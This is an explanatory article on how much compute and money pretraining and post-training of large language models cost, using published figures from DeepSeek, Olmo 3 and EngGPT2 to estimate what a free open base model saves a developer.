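# The Cost of Pretraining and Post-Training, and What an Open Base Model Saves a Developer

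## What do pretraining and post-training do, and how is their cost counted?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pretraining runs the network over trillions of tokens and produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns the base model into a chat assistant, a model that reasons at length before it answers, or an agent that works through a task with software tools.

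Both stages run on large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), and training a strong model costs at least a few million dollars. Some companies publish their models' weights for download ("open weights"), so anyone with enough hardware can run the models and train them further. A developer who starts from a published base model does not have to pay for pretraining. How much that saves depends on pretraining's share of the total, which varies with whether one counts tokens, arithmetic, GPU-hours or dollars.

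### The stages, one by one

In pretraining, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the true next token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six fully open models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The institute's pretraining data include about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other models generated. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and accounts for most of the compute.

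Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data, and the result is still a base model, though a better prepared one. The developers trained K2-Horizon on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material: long documents, worked reasoning, code, and records of agents using tools. Over four steps, they also extended its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, from about 8,000 to about 512,000 tokens.

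"Mid-training" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes this and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. According to Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, some of the literature calls the same stage continued pretraining. It helps to distinguish the terms by who does the training. Mid-training is a planned stage in the original developer's run, while continued pretraining also includes cases where an outsider downloads a finished base model and trains it further on selected data.

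In most recipes, the next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question, where the base model might have continued it with more questions. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but usually only the answer counts towards the training objective. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), an experiment with the small open model OLMo 2 1B, the objective at this stage covers only the assistant's tokens.

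Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting version. This changes how the model responds without changing its knowledge. For example, K2-Horizon's 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models tended to fall into repetitive loops after long training on agent tasks, so their developers built preference pairs from the looping outputs and trained the models briefly on them.

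Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards needs tasks and a way to tell success from failure, but no example answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, described the process in an early-2025 analysis of R1, the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question in a batch, the model generates a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, and a checker gives each one a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so an attempt counts as good only if it scored above the average. The program then shifts the model's weights towards the better attempts, with a penalty for moving too far from the current model, and repeats the process with new questions. If every attempt in a group fails, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

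The checker can be simple. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess puzzles and gave a reward of 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. Agent tasks use a more elaborate setup. K2-Horizon's largest model acted in sandboxes, on search engines and with simulated users, and a verifier scored the outcome.

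Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student is instruction-tuned on them. In the on-policy form, the student writes the answers, and the teacher's probabilities for each token are used to correct it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used distillation from R1 to improve the reasoning of its general model, V3. The company Reflection trained separate specialist versions of one base model and then merged them into a single model with on-policy distillation, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

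In practice, the order of these steps varies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) followed the textbook sequence of instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning for its reasoning model, with gains at each stage. K2-Horizon went straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning. Its developers trained five specialists in parallel, merged their weights in a few minutes, and only then ran supervised fine-tuning to fix the merged model's remaining weaknesses.

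For two small open models, the post-training data contain less than 1% as many tokens as the pretraining data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures. SmolLM3 used 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in mid-training and 37.5 billion distinct tokens in post-training. The corresponding figures for Olmo 3 7B are 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion. But tokens are a poor measure of cost, because a token of reinforcement learning takes more arithmetic than a token of pretraining, and that arithmetic runs less efficiently.

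### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, a single rule of thumb covers nearly every published estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as much computation, adding 4 FLOP. Running a model without training it requires only the forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

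The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which now dominate among large open models. Such a network contains many parallel blocks, the experts, and routes each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion for any given token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

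Counting all 671 billion parameters would overstate the figure eighteenfold.

The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training infrastructure, accounts for this by adding 12 × layers × width × context length per token. For K2-Horizon's largest model, the added term is about a quarter of the main one at the pretraining length of 8,192 tokens. At 512,000 tokens it is nearly seventeen times the main one, though a model that attends only backwards can skip half of the attention work. The rule therefore works well for ordinary pretraining but becomes less accurate when training on very long documents or agent sessions.

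Reinforcement learning needs a different sum, because the model has to produce its own training data before it can learn from them. Shen and colleagues give the count in an appendix. Write N for the active parameters and T for the rollout tokens, adding up prompt and response over every attempt at every task:

- generating the rollouts: 2 × N × T
- passing them through a reference model: 2 × N × T
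- updating the weights: 6 × N × T

The total is 10 × N × T. The reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier version, and its pass is used to measure how far the model in training has drifted, not whether an answer is right. Many recipes drop this pass, which reduces the total to 8 × N × T. The formula leaves out grading. That is reasonable for chess moves or sums, where a trivial program compares two strings, but some developers use another language model as the grader, and its forward passes add to the total.

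A rollout token thus takes between a third and two thirds more arithmetic than a pretraining token on the same model. At 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token, reinforcement learning on a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need roughly 8.9 trillion rollout tokens to match the compute used in pretraining. Architecture can also change the compute per token. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-V3's unusual form of attention doubles the compute for generation, from 2 to 4 FLOP per active parameter, at an average length of 4,000 tokens.

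### From arithmetic to dollars

Nobody buys FLOP directly. Developers pay for GPU-hours, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, convert one into the other like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the workload achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For the H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

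DeepSeek published V3's GPU-hours, so the formula can be used to calculate its utilisation. Pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, from which Epoch AI calculated a utilisation of about 23% of the 8-bit peak. The same run's utilisation is about 35% of the 16-bit peak, so a utilisation figure means little unless the peak is specified. At Denain and Wu's range of prices, those hours cost between $4 million and $8 million, which covers the final training run but not the experiments that led up to it.

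Ettinger and colleagues measured 41% to 43% on the Olmo 3 models, which are dense, so every parameter is used for every token. Mixture-of-experts models tend to do worse because their experts are on different chips and tokens must be sent between them. Epoch AI estimated that just sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass could have taken over 11 days of DeepSeek's 55-day run if the engineers had not overlapped most of this communication with other work.

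Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently. The model generates text one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active weights from memory for each token, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory unless it is serving many rollouts at once. Rollouts also finish at different times, and an agent's rollout may sit idle while a test suite runs. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents can build other agents. In its hardware traces, pretraining and mid-training kept all four GPUs busy most consistently, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts with idle gaps between. These were small jobs controlled by an AI agent, and the traces record whether a chip was in use, not how fast it was calculating, so they illustrate the inefficiency but don't measure it.

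Estimates of the size of the gap rest mainly on assumptions. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 23% for pretraining and either 10% or about 3% for reinforcement learning. At these midpoints, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs a little over twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining on the main text's figures, and about seven times as much on the appendix's. Opinion at Epoch AI has also changed. Its early-2025 analysis of R1 dismissed a utilisation of around 5% in reinforcement learning as unrealistically low, but a year later both of Denain and Wu's ranges include it.

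### Share by stage and share by developer

Suppose a newcomer downloads a base model that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, about as much as DeepSeek-V3. The newcomer continues pretraining it on code, then trains it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The amounts below are invented for illustration.

| Work | Who pays | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base | Original developer | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
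| Continued pretraining | Newcomer | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | Newcomer | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

The newcomer has supplied 3.0 of the model's 6.3 units of compute, or 48%. Post-training makes up 1.0 of the 6.3, or 16%. The first figure is a share by developer and the second is a share by stage. If the newcomer doubles its continued pretraining, its share rises to 60% while the post-training share falls to 12%. A statement that a company did half the training on top of someone else's base is therefore no evidence that post-training now uses as much compute as pretraining. People often confuse these two shares in public debate. Epoch AI noticed a more basic confusion after R1 came out, when people frequently confused the pretraining phase with the reinforcement learning phase.

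Replication means independently reaching the capability of a given model. The target model needs to be named each time, because matching last year's best model is much easier than matching today's. The saving factor measures how much a free base model helps a developer. It is the total compute for a model, including its base, divided by the compute still needed when the base is provided for free. This makes it the inverse of the newcomer's share by developer, and the share by stage is not used to calculate it.

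In the example, the saving factor measured in FLOP is 6.3 ÷ 3.0, or 2.1. It is lower in dollars because the free part is all pretraining, which is the cheapest per FLOP, while part of what remains is more expensive reinforcement learning. The factor drops to about 1.8 if reinforcement learning runs at 10% utilisation, and to about 1.4 at 3%.

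## How large is the share of post-training in published training runs?

Among developers who trained their own base model and published the costs by stage, post-training took between 0.2% and about 10% of the final training run. The low figures come from models that answer directly, and the high ones from reasoning models, which go through much longer reinforcement learning. The table lists cases where a developer published enough to calculate the share or a lower limit on it. The base includes pretraining, mid-training and context-window extension, and post-training includes everything after that.

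| Model | Chip | Base (thousand GPU-hours) | Post-training (thousand GPU-hours) | Post-training share | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800 | 2,783 | 5 | 0.2% | 560 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | H800 | 2,783 | 147 | 5.0% | 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (2025) | H100 | 244 | 6.6 | 2.6% | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (2025) | H100 | 244 | 12.5 | 4.9% | 21 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct (2025) | H100 | 1,103 | 25.2 | 2.2% | 45 |
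| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | H100 | 1,103 | 114.6 | 9.4% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | not given | not given | not given | over 9% | under 11 |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | A100 | 249 | 4 | 1.6% | 63 |

The saving factor in the last column assumes that an outsider gets the base model for free and repeats the developer's post-training exactly. The outsider then pays only for post-training, so in this case the share by developer equals the share by stage. The factor covers only final runs, but an outsider would also need to run its own experiments.

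The hours come from the developers' own accounts of their runs, except for V3.2, for which DeepSeek gave only a lower limit on its post-training budget relative to the cost of pretraining. The shares are comparable between rows but the hours are not, because an A100 has about a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The table leaves out companies that train further on someone else's base, such as the coding company Cursor, because their figures divide the total by developer rather than by training stage.

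### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours: 2,664,000 for pretraining, 119,000 for context extension and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million, including $10,000 for post-training. Post-training would take about two and a half hours on the 2,048 GPUs that DeepSeek used for pretraining.

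The post-training figure is so small partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation from an R1-series model, and the cost table leaves out that model's training. Its reinforcement learning alone very likely took more than 5,000 GPU-hours, since R1-Zero, from the same series, took about 101,000.

R1 came out in January 2025 without a cost figure. In September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gave the missing numbers in a supplement to their article in *Nature*. They list three items, again at $2 per GPU-hour:

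- R1-Zero: 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000
- creating data for supervised fine-tuning: 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000
- R1 itself: 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000

The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. The split agrees with the running times in the same supplement. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,376 GPU-hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours, or 40,960 GPU-hours.

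DeepSeek made R1-Zero, a separate model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base. R1 started again from that base, but some of its fine-tuning data came from cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs. The table includes R1-Zero in R1's cost because a developer following DeepSeek's route would have to train both. This is a matter of judgement, and excluding R1-Zero would lower the post-training share from 5.0% to 1.6%.

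Supervised fine-tuning was a minor expense. The preprint of the same study, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a set of about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion. DeepSeek trained on this set for two to three passes. At the speed of V3's pretraining, 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, that would take roughly 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours. Long examples may run more slowly, but this estimate suggests that DeepSeek spent more on generating the examples than on training with them.

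Some newspapers and broadcasters reported the $294,000 as the cost of the whole model, as in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. But R1 was trained from V3's base, which cost $5.57 million on the same assumptions. Together they come to about $5.86 million, twenty times the figure in the headline. The article also reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. Those hours account for only $82,000 of the $294,000, and the rest went to R1-Zero and the data. None of these figures includes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, which used A100s and a 30-billion-parameter model.

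The $294,000 is only what DeepSeek's final runs cost once it already had the base model. Because DeepSeek published V3's weights, anyone else could have started from the same model.

In early 2025, before DeepSeek published this number, Epoch AI estimated that the GPU time to get from V3 to R1 cost about $1 million, more than three times the later figure. The main difficulty was estimating the batch size, the number of rollouts in each training step. Epoch AI took it from an earlier DeepSeek paper, which used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, or 65,536 rollouts. With 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, this gave about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero alone.

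The published hours make that implausible. At the speed of V3's pretraining, 101,000 GPU-hours would yield only about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate, and reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently than pretraining. The batch was probably much smaller. In a comparable experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or 512 rollouts per step. Epoch AI had called the batch size its biggest source of uncertainty. Estimates for closed laboratories rest on even less information, so they are likely to have errors this large too.

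### Instruction tuning and reasoning training on the same base

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a cleaner comparison, because its developers turned the same base into two kinds of model. The Instruct variant answers directly, and the Think variant writes out long reasoning first. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, published the GPU-hours and energy use of every stage. They measured the power draw of the GPUs at intervals of less than a second, then multiplied it by about 2.1 to cover the rest of the servers and the data centre. The GPU-hours are therefore measurements, while the energy totals are partly estimates. The figures for the 32-billion-parameter model are:

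| Stage | GPU-hours | Data-centre energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 6 trillion tokens | 1,050,287 | 1,423 |
| Mid-training, two runs of 100 billion tokens | 29,058 | 41 |
| Context extension, 50 billion tokens | 23,497 | 27 |
| Reasoning SFT, two runs of 22 billion tokens | 18,070 | 25 |
| Think: preference training (DPO) | 661 | 0.5 |
| Think: reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 98 |
| Instruct: instruction SFT | 647 | 0.9 |
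| Instruct: preference training (DPO) | 775 | 0.4 |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning | 5,706 | 4.3 |

Morrison and colleagues group the first four rows as a shared base of 1,120,912 GPU-hours, then add 96,561 for Think and 7,128 for Instruct. This makes post-training 7.9% of the Think model's total and 0.6% of the Instruct model's. The shared base includes the reasoning SFT (supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning) because both variants start from it. Starting there improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. But this stage is post-training by the usual definition, and counting its 18,070 GPU-hours that way raises the shares to the 9.4% for Think and 2.2% for Instruct in the first table.

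Think's own post-training used 17 times as much energy as Instruct's, but only 13.5 times as many GPU-hours. The ratios differ because reinforcement learning splits the GPUs into two groups. One group generates rollouts and draws about 600 watts per GPU, while the other updates the weights and draws only 130 to 220 watts, since it spends most of its time waiting. Think's generating group used 2.5 times as many GPU-hours as its updating group, while Instruct's two groups used equal hours, so Think's GPUs drew more power on average. A developer who rents GPUs also pays for the time they spend waiting, so GPU-hours are a better guide to cost than energy.

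Reinforcement learning used far more GPU-hours per token than the other stages. The Think model's weight updates in this stage processed 18.7 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the number in pretraining, but the stage took 9% as many GPU-hours, or about 29 times as many per token. For the reasoning SFT, the ratio was only a little over two. The arithmetic of reinforcement learning explains a factor of at most 1.7, so most of the gap must come from slow generation, idle chips and longer texts. If the developers discarded some rollouts before the update, the gap per generated token is smaller.

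Instruction tuning in the narrow sense, meaning supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers and the preference training after it, takes very little compute by comparison. It took 1,422 GPU-hours for the 32B Instruct model, or 0.13% of its total, and 392 GPU-hours for the 7B model, or 0.16%. V3's whole post-training is in the same range, at 0.2%. So the common claim that instruction tuning takes less than 1% of compute is correct if it covers only these steps. But the 7B Instruct model's full post-training reaches 1.7% even without the shared reasoning SFT, mostly because of reinforcement learning.

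Reasoning training takes a larger and less predictable share. Post-training took 4.9% of the GPU-hours for Olmo's 7B Think model and 9.4% for the 32B, although both were pretrained on the same number of tokens. The 32B trained on about twice as many tokens during reinforcement learning. At DeepSeek's assumed $2 per GPU-hour, post-training the 32B would have cost about $229,000, close to R1's $294,000. Its post-training share is nearly twice R1's because its base took only 40% as many GPU-hours as V3, the base for R1. A low post-training share can therefore result from either an expensive base or cheap post-training.

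These shares also depend on whether producing training data counts as post-training. Olmo 3's developers used the Frontier supercomputer to generate examples for SFT and preference training, and to screen out reinforcement learning tasks that were too easy. This took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips, which Morrison and colleagues list separately because they are not comparable with H100 hours. They estimate that this work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final runs of both model sizes, including pretraining. If this work were counted as post-training, post-training would account for more than half of the combined emissions. DeepSeek's figure for R1 includes data creation, but only the 5,000 GPU-hours for the fine-tuning set.

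### Shares of time and shares of arithmetic

EngGPT2 shows how much the unit matters. It is a mixture-of-experts model for Italian and English that the Italian company Engineering Group trained from scratch on 2.5 trillion tokens. It has 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, report both the GPU-hours and the FLOP for each stage:

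| Stage | A100 GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP | Share of GPU-hours | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² | 93% | 97% |
| Context extension | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Post-training | 4,000 | about 8% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The GPU-hours are rounded counts. The developers calculated the FLOP by multiplying the hours by the chip's peak speed and the utilisation they observed. For post-training they give only the total, which works out to a utilisation of about 8%. They attribute the low utilisation to text generation, frequent synchronisation between chips, evaluation steps and small batches. The whole run cost about €500,000 at an assumed €2 per GPU-hour.

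Post-training here means supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the merging of model weights. It takes 1.6% of the GPU-hours but 0.6% of the FLOP, so it used "under 1% of compute" only if compute is measured in FLOP. R1's 5.0% and the Olmo figures are shares of GPU-hours. The corresponding shares of FLOP are lower where reinforcement learning ran less efficiently than pretraining.

### DeepSeek's later models

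*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists low spending on post-training as one of three reasons why open models were falling behind closed ones on difficult tasks. DeepSeek responded with a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. This is more than 9% of the cost of the two stages combined, the measure used in the first table.

DeepSeek did not give a figure in GPU-hours or specify which pretraining it meant. V3.2 is the same size as V3. If DeepSeek meant V3's original pretraining, the post-training budget exceeded 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000 at $2 an hour, which is at least 1.8 times what R1 took. But V3.2 also went through continued pretraining on about 946 billion tokens to adapt it to a new form of attention that needs less computation on long texts. If DeepSeek counted that too, the minimum post-training budget would be higher.

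The money paid for more varied training than R1 had received. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists from the same base model in mathematics, programming, general reasoning and three kinds of agent work. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For the agent work, DeepSeek built more than 1,800 task environments and 85,000 prompts. The 10% figure is the company's description of its own budget, so it is weaker evidence than Olmo 3's stage-by-stage records, but it is consistent with them. Post-training Olmo's 32B Think model took 10.4% as many GPU-hours as training its base model.

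For the next generation, DeepSeek published less about costs. The pretraining and post-training chapters of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contain no GPU-hours, no dollar figures and no share for either stage. They do give enough to estimate the arithmetic of pretraining with the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter and token:

- V4-Pro: 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
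- V4-Flash: 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Pro thus took nearly three times as much arithmetic to pretrain as V3, while V4-Flash took about a quarter less than V3. Post-training can't be estimated the same way without the number of rollout tokens. DeepSeek again trained specialists with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. That change could have raised or lowered post-training's share.

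GPU-hours would in any case leave out part of the expense, such as the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train agents. These are isolated computers in which a model can execute commands, and a single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of them at once. Reports on other models also describe the scale of training without giving enough information to work out its cost. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), on an open reasoning model with 560 billion parameters, describes reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of accelerators, but the cost can't be calculated without knowing how long they ran.

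Even if post-training's share stayed constant, the compute it uses would grow as pretraining runs get larger. If V4-Pro's post-training took 10% as much compute as its pretraining, it would need about 10²⁴ FLOP, close to a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

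## Why does reinforcement learning take a growing share of compute?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, and those attempts cost more to generate as the tasks get harder. A hard task needs more and longer attempts, but each one still receives only a single score. Developers also started out spending very little on reinforcement learning. A company that spends 1% as much on it as on pretraining can increase that spending tenfold and raise the combined cost of the two by only about 9%.

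### The cost of one update

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt 48 mathematics problems 16 times each, or 768 attempts, for every update of its weights. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, the model generates about 7.7 million tokens per update and receives only 768 scores. In pretraining, the same number of tokens would provide about 7.7 million predictions to correct.

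The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, so it needs many attempts at each task. If it solves a task once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time, and the compute for those groups is wasted. Khatri and colleagues excluded from the update any group with all failures or all successes, and permanently dropped any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Dropping easy problems saves compute on future attempts, but generating an excluded group takes as much compute as generating any other.

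Success also gets rarer as tasks get longer. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified learner that gets a reward only if it makes every decision in a sequence correctly. With six decisions, a learner that gets each one right 60% of the time succeeds in about 5% of attempts, while one that gets each right 90% of the time succeeds in 53%. Rewards are therefore rare at first, so the learner improves slowly for a long time before it speeds up. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand shortens this slow period, both in the simplified model and in a test with the small language model OLMo-2 1B on school mathematics.

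Morrison and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 reasoning models' rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens during training, with a maximum of 32,768. Generating rollouts took 87% of the energy used to train the 32-billion-parameter Think model after the stages it shares with the Instruct model. The chips that update the weights were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts.

The developers used continuous batching, which starts a new rollout as soon as an old one finishes, and estimate that this alone prevented 54% waste. They also let generation continue during weight updates and loaded the new weights into rollouts already under way. Even with these changes, the longest rollouts held up the rest. Adding more generating chips does not fully solve the problem, because the model has to write each rollout one token at a time.

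Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement learning's share to keep rising. Reasoning models are becoming the default, and an agent's rollout contains actions and their results as well as reasoning, which could make it orders of magnitude longer. The number of attempts multiplies with their length, so a task that needs four times as many attempts, each ten times as long, takes forty times as many tokens to train on.

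### How much a model can learn from one score

The philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on this imbalance in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For pretraining, he estimates how much the model can learn from seeing the true next token:

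- about 16 bits if the model knows nothing, because that is what it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000
- about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is
- about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can guess a good deal from the context

As a rough check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. The model could therefore store about 3 bits per training token.

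In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, each attempt yields at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, an attempt yields 0.47 bits, and at 99% it yields 0.08. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, the maximum is therefore 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that an agent needs about a million output tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour and a half. For such a task, the maximum per token is about three million times lower than in pretraining.

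Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn in either stage. He adds that a score with partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum.

The last caveat weakens the argument considerably. The arithmetic explains why reinforcement learning uses so many tokens, but not how much those tokens improve the model. DeepSeek turned V3's base into a strong reasoning model with 5% of the total GPU-hours. That would be hard to explain if a model's ability depended on the number of bits it had received. Ord explains this by saying that reinforcement learning produces great depth in the trained skills, while pretraining gives breadth across thousands of subjects that nobody chose in advance.

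### What more reinforcement learning buys

Later in October 2025, Ord estimated how quickly performance rises with more reinforcement learning. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the compute used in training and in answering questions, known as inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, and because the compute axes are logarithmic, the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. By this estimate, reinforcement learning compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

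Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that increasing pretraining compute 100-fold, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, gives the same gain as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. By his comparison, reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching the 100-fold increase in pretraining would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

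These poor returns mattered little while the stage was small, as simple arithmetic shows:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | RL share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 91% |

Raising reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute only doubles the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning could soon no longer grow much without greatly increasing the total.

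Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that reinforcement learning pays off largely by letting models use longer outputs, but cautioned that data on its returns are limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Algorithms have probably also improved since then. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe's performance climbed more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, although at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a small part of the total cost.

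Epoch AI also said that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, in April 2025 one OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, a newer one used 5 million to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI was writing about users' bills, but rollouts are also inference, so many of the same savings make training cheaper.

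The disputed slope has a large effect on the result because it sets an exponent. If better algorithms double the slope, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by a given factor helps as much as multiplying inference compute by the same factor, and Ord's factor of a million falls to a thousand. There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments, because a constant-factor loss of efficiency, however large, would shift reinforcement learning's curve but not flatten it. Ord accepted this when a reader pointed it out. Longer rollouts could explain part of the flattening. R1-Zero's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, and if length rises in proportion to the number of updates, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many updates.

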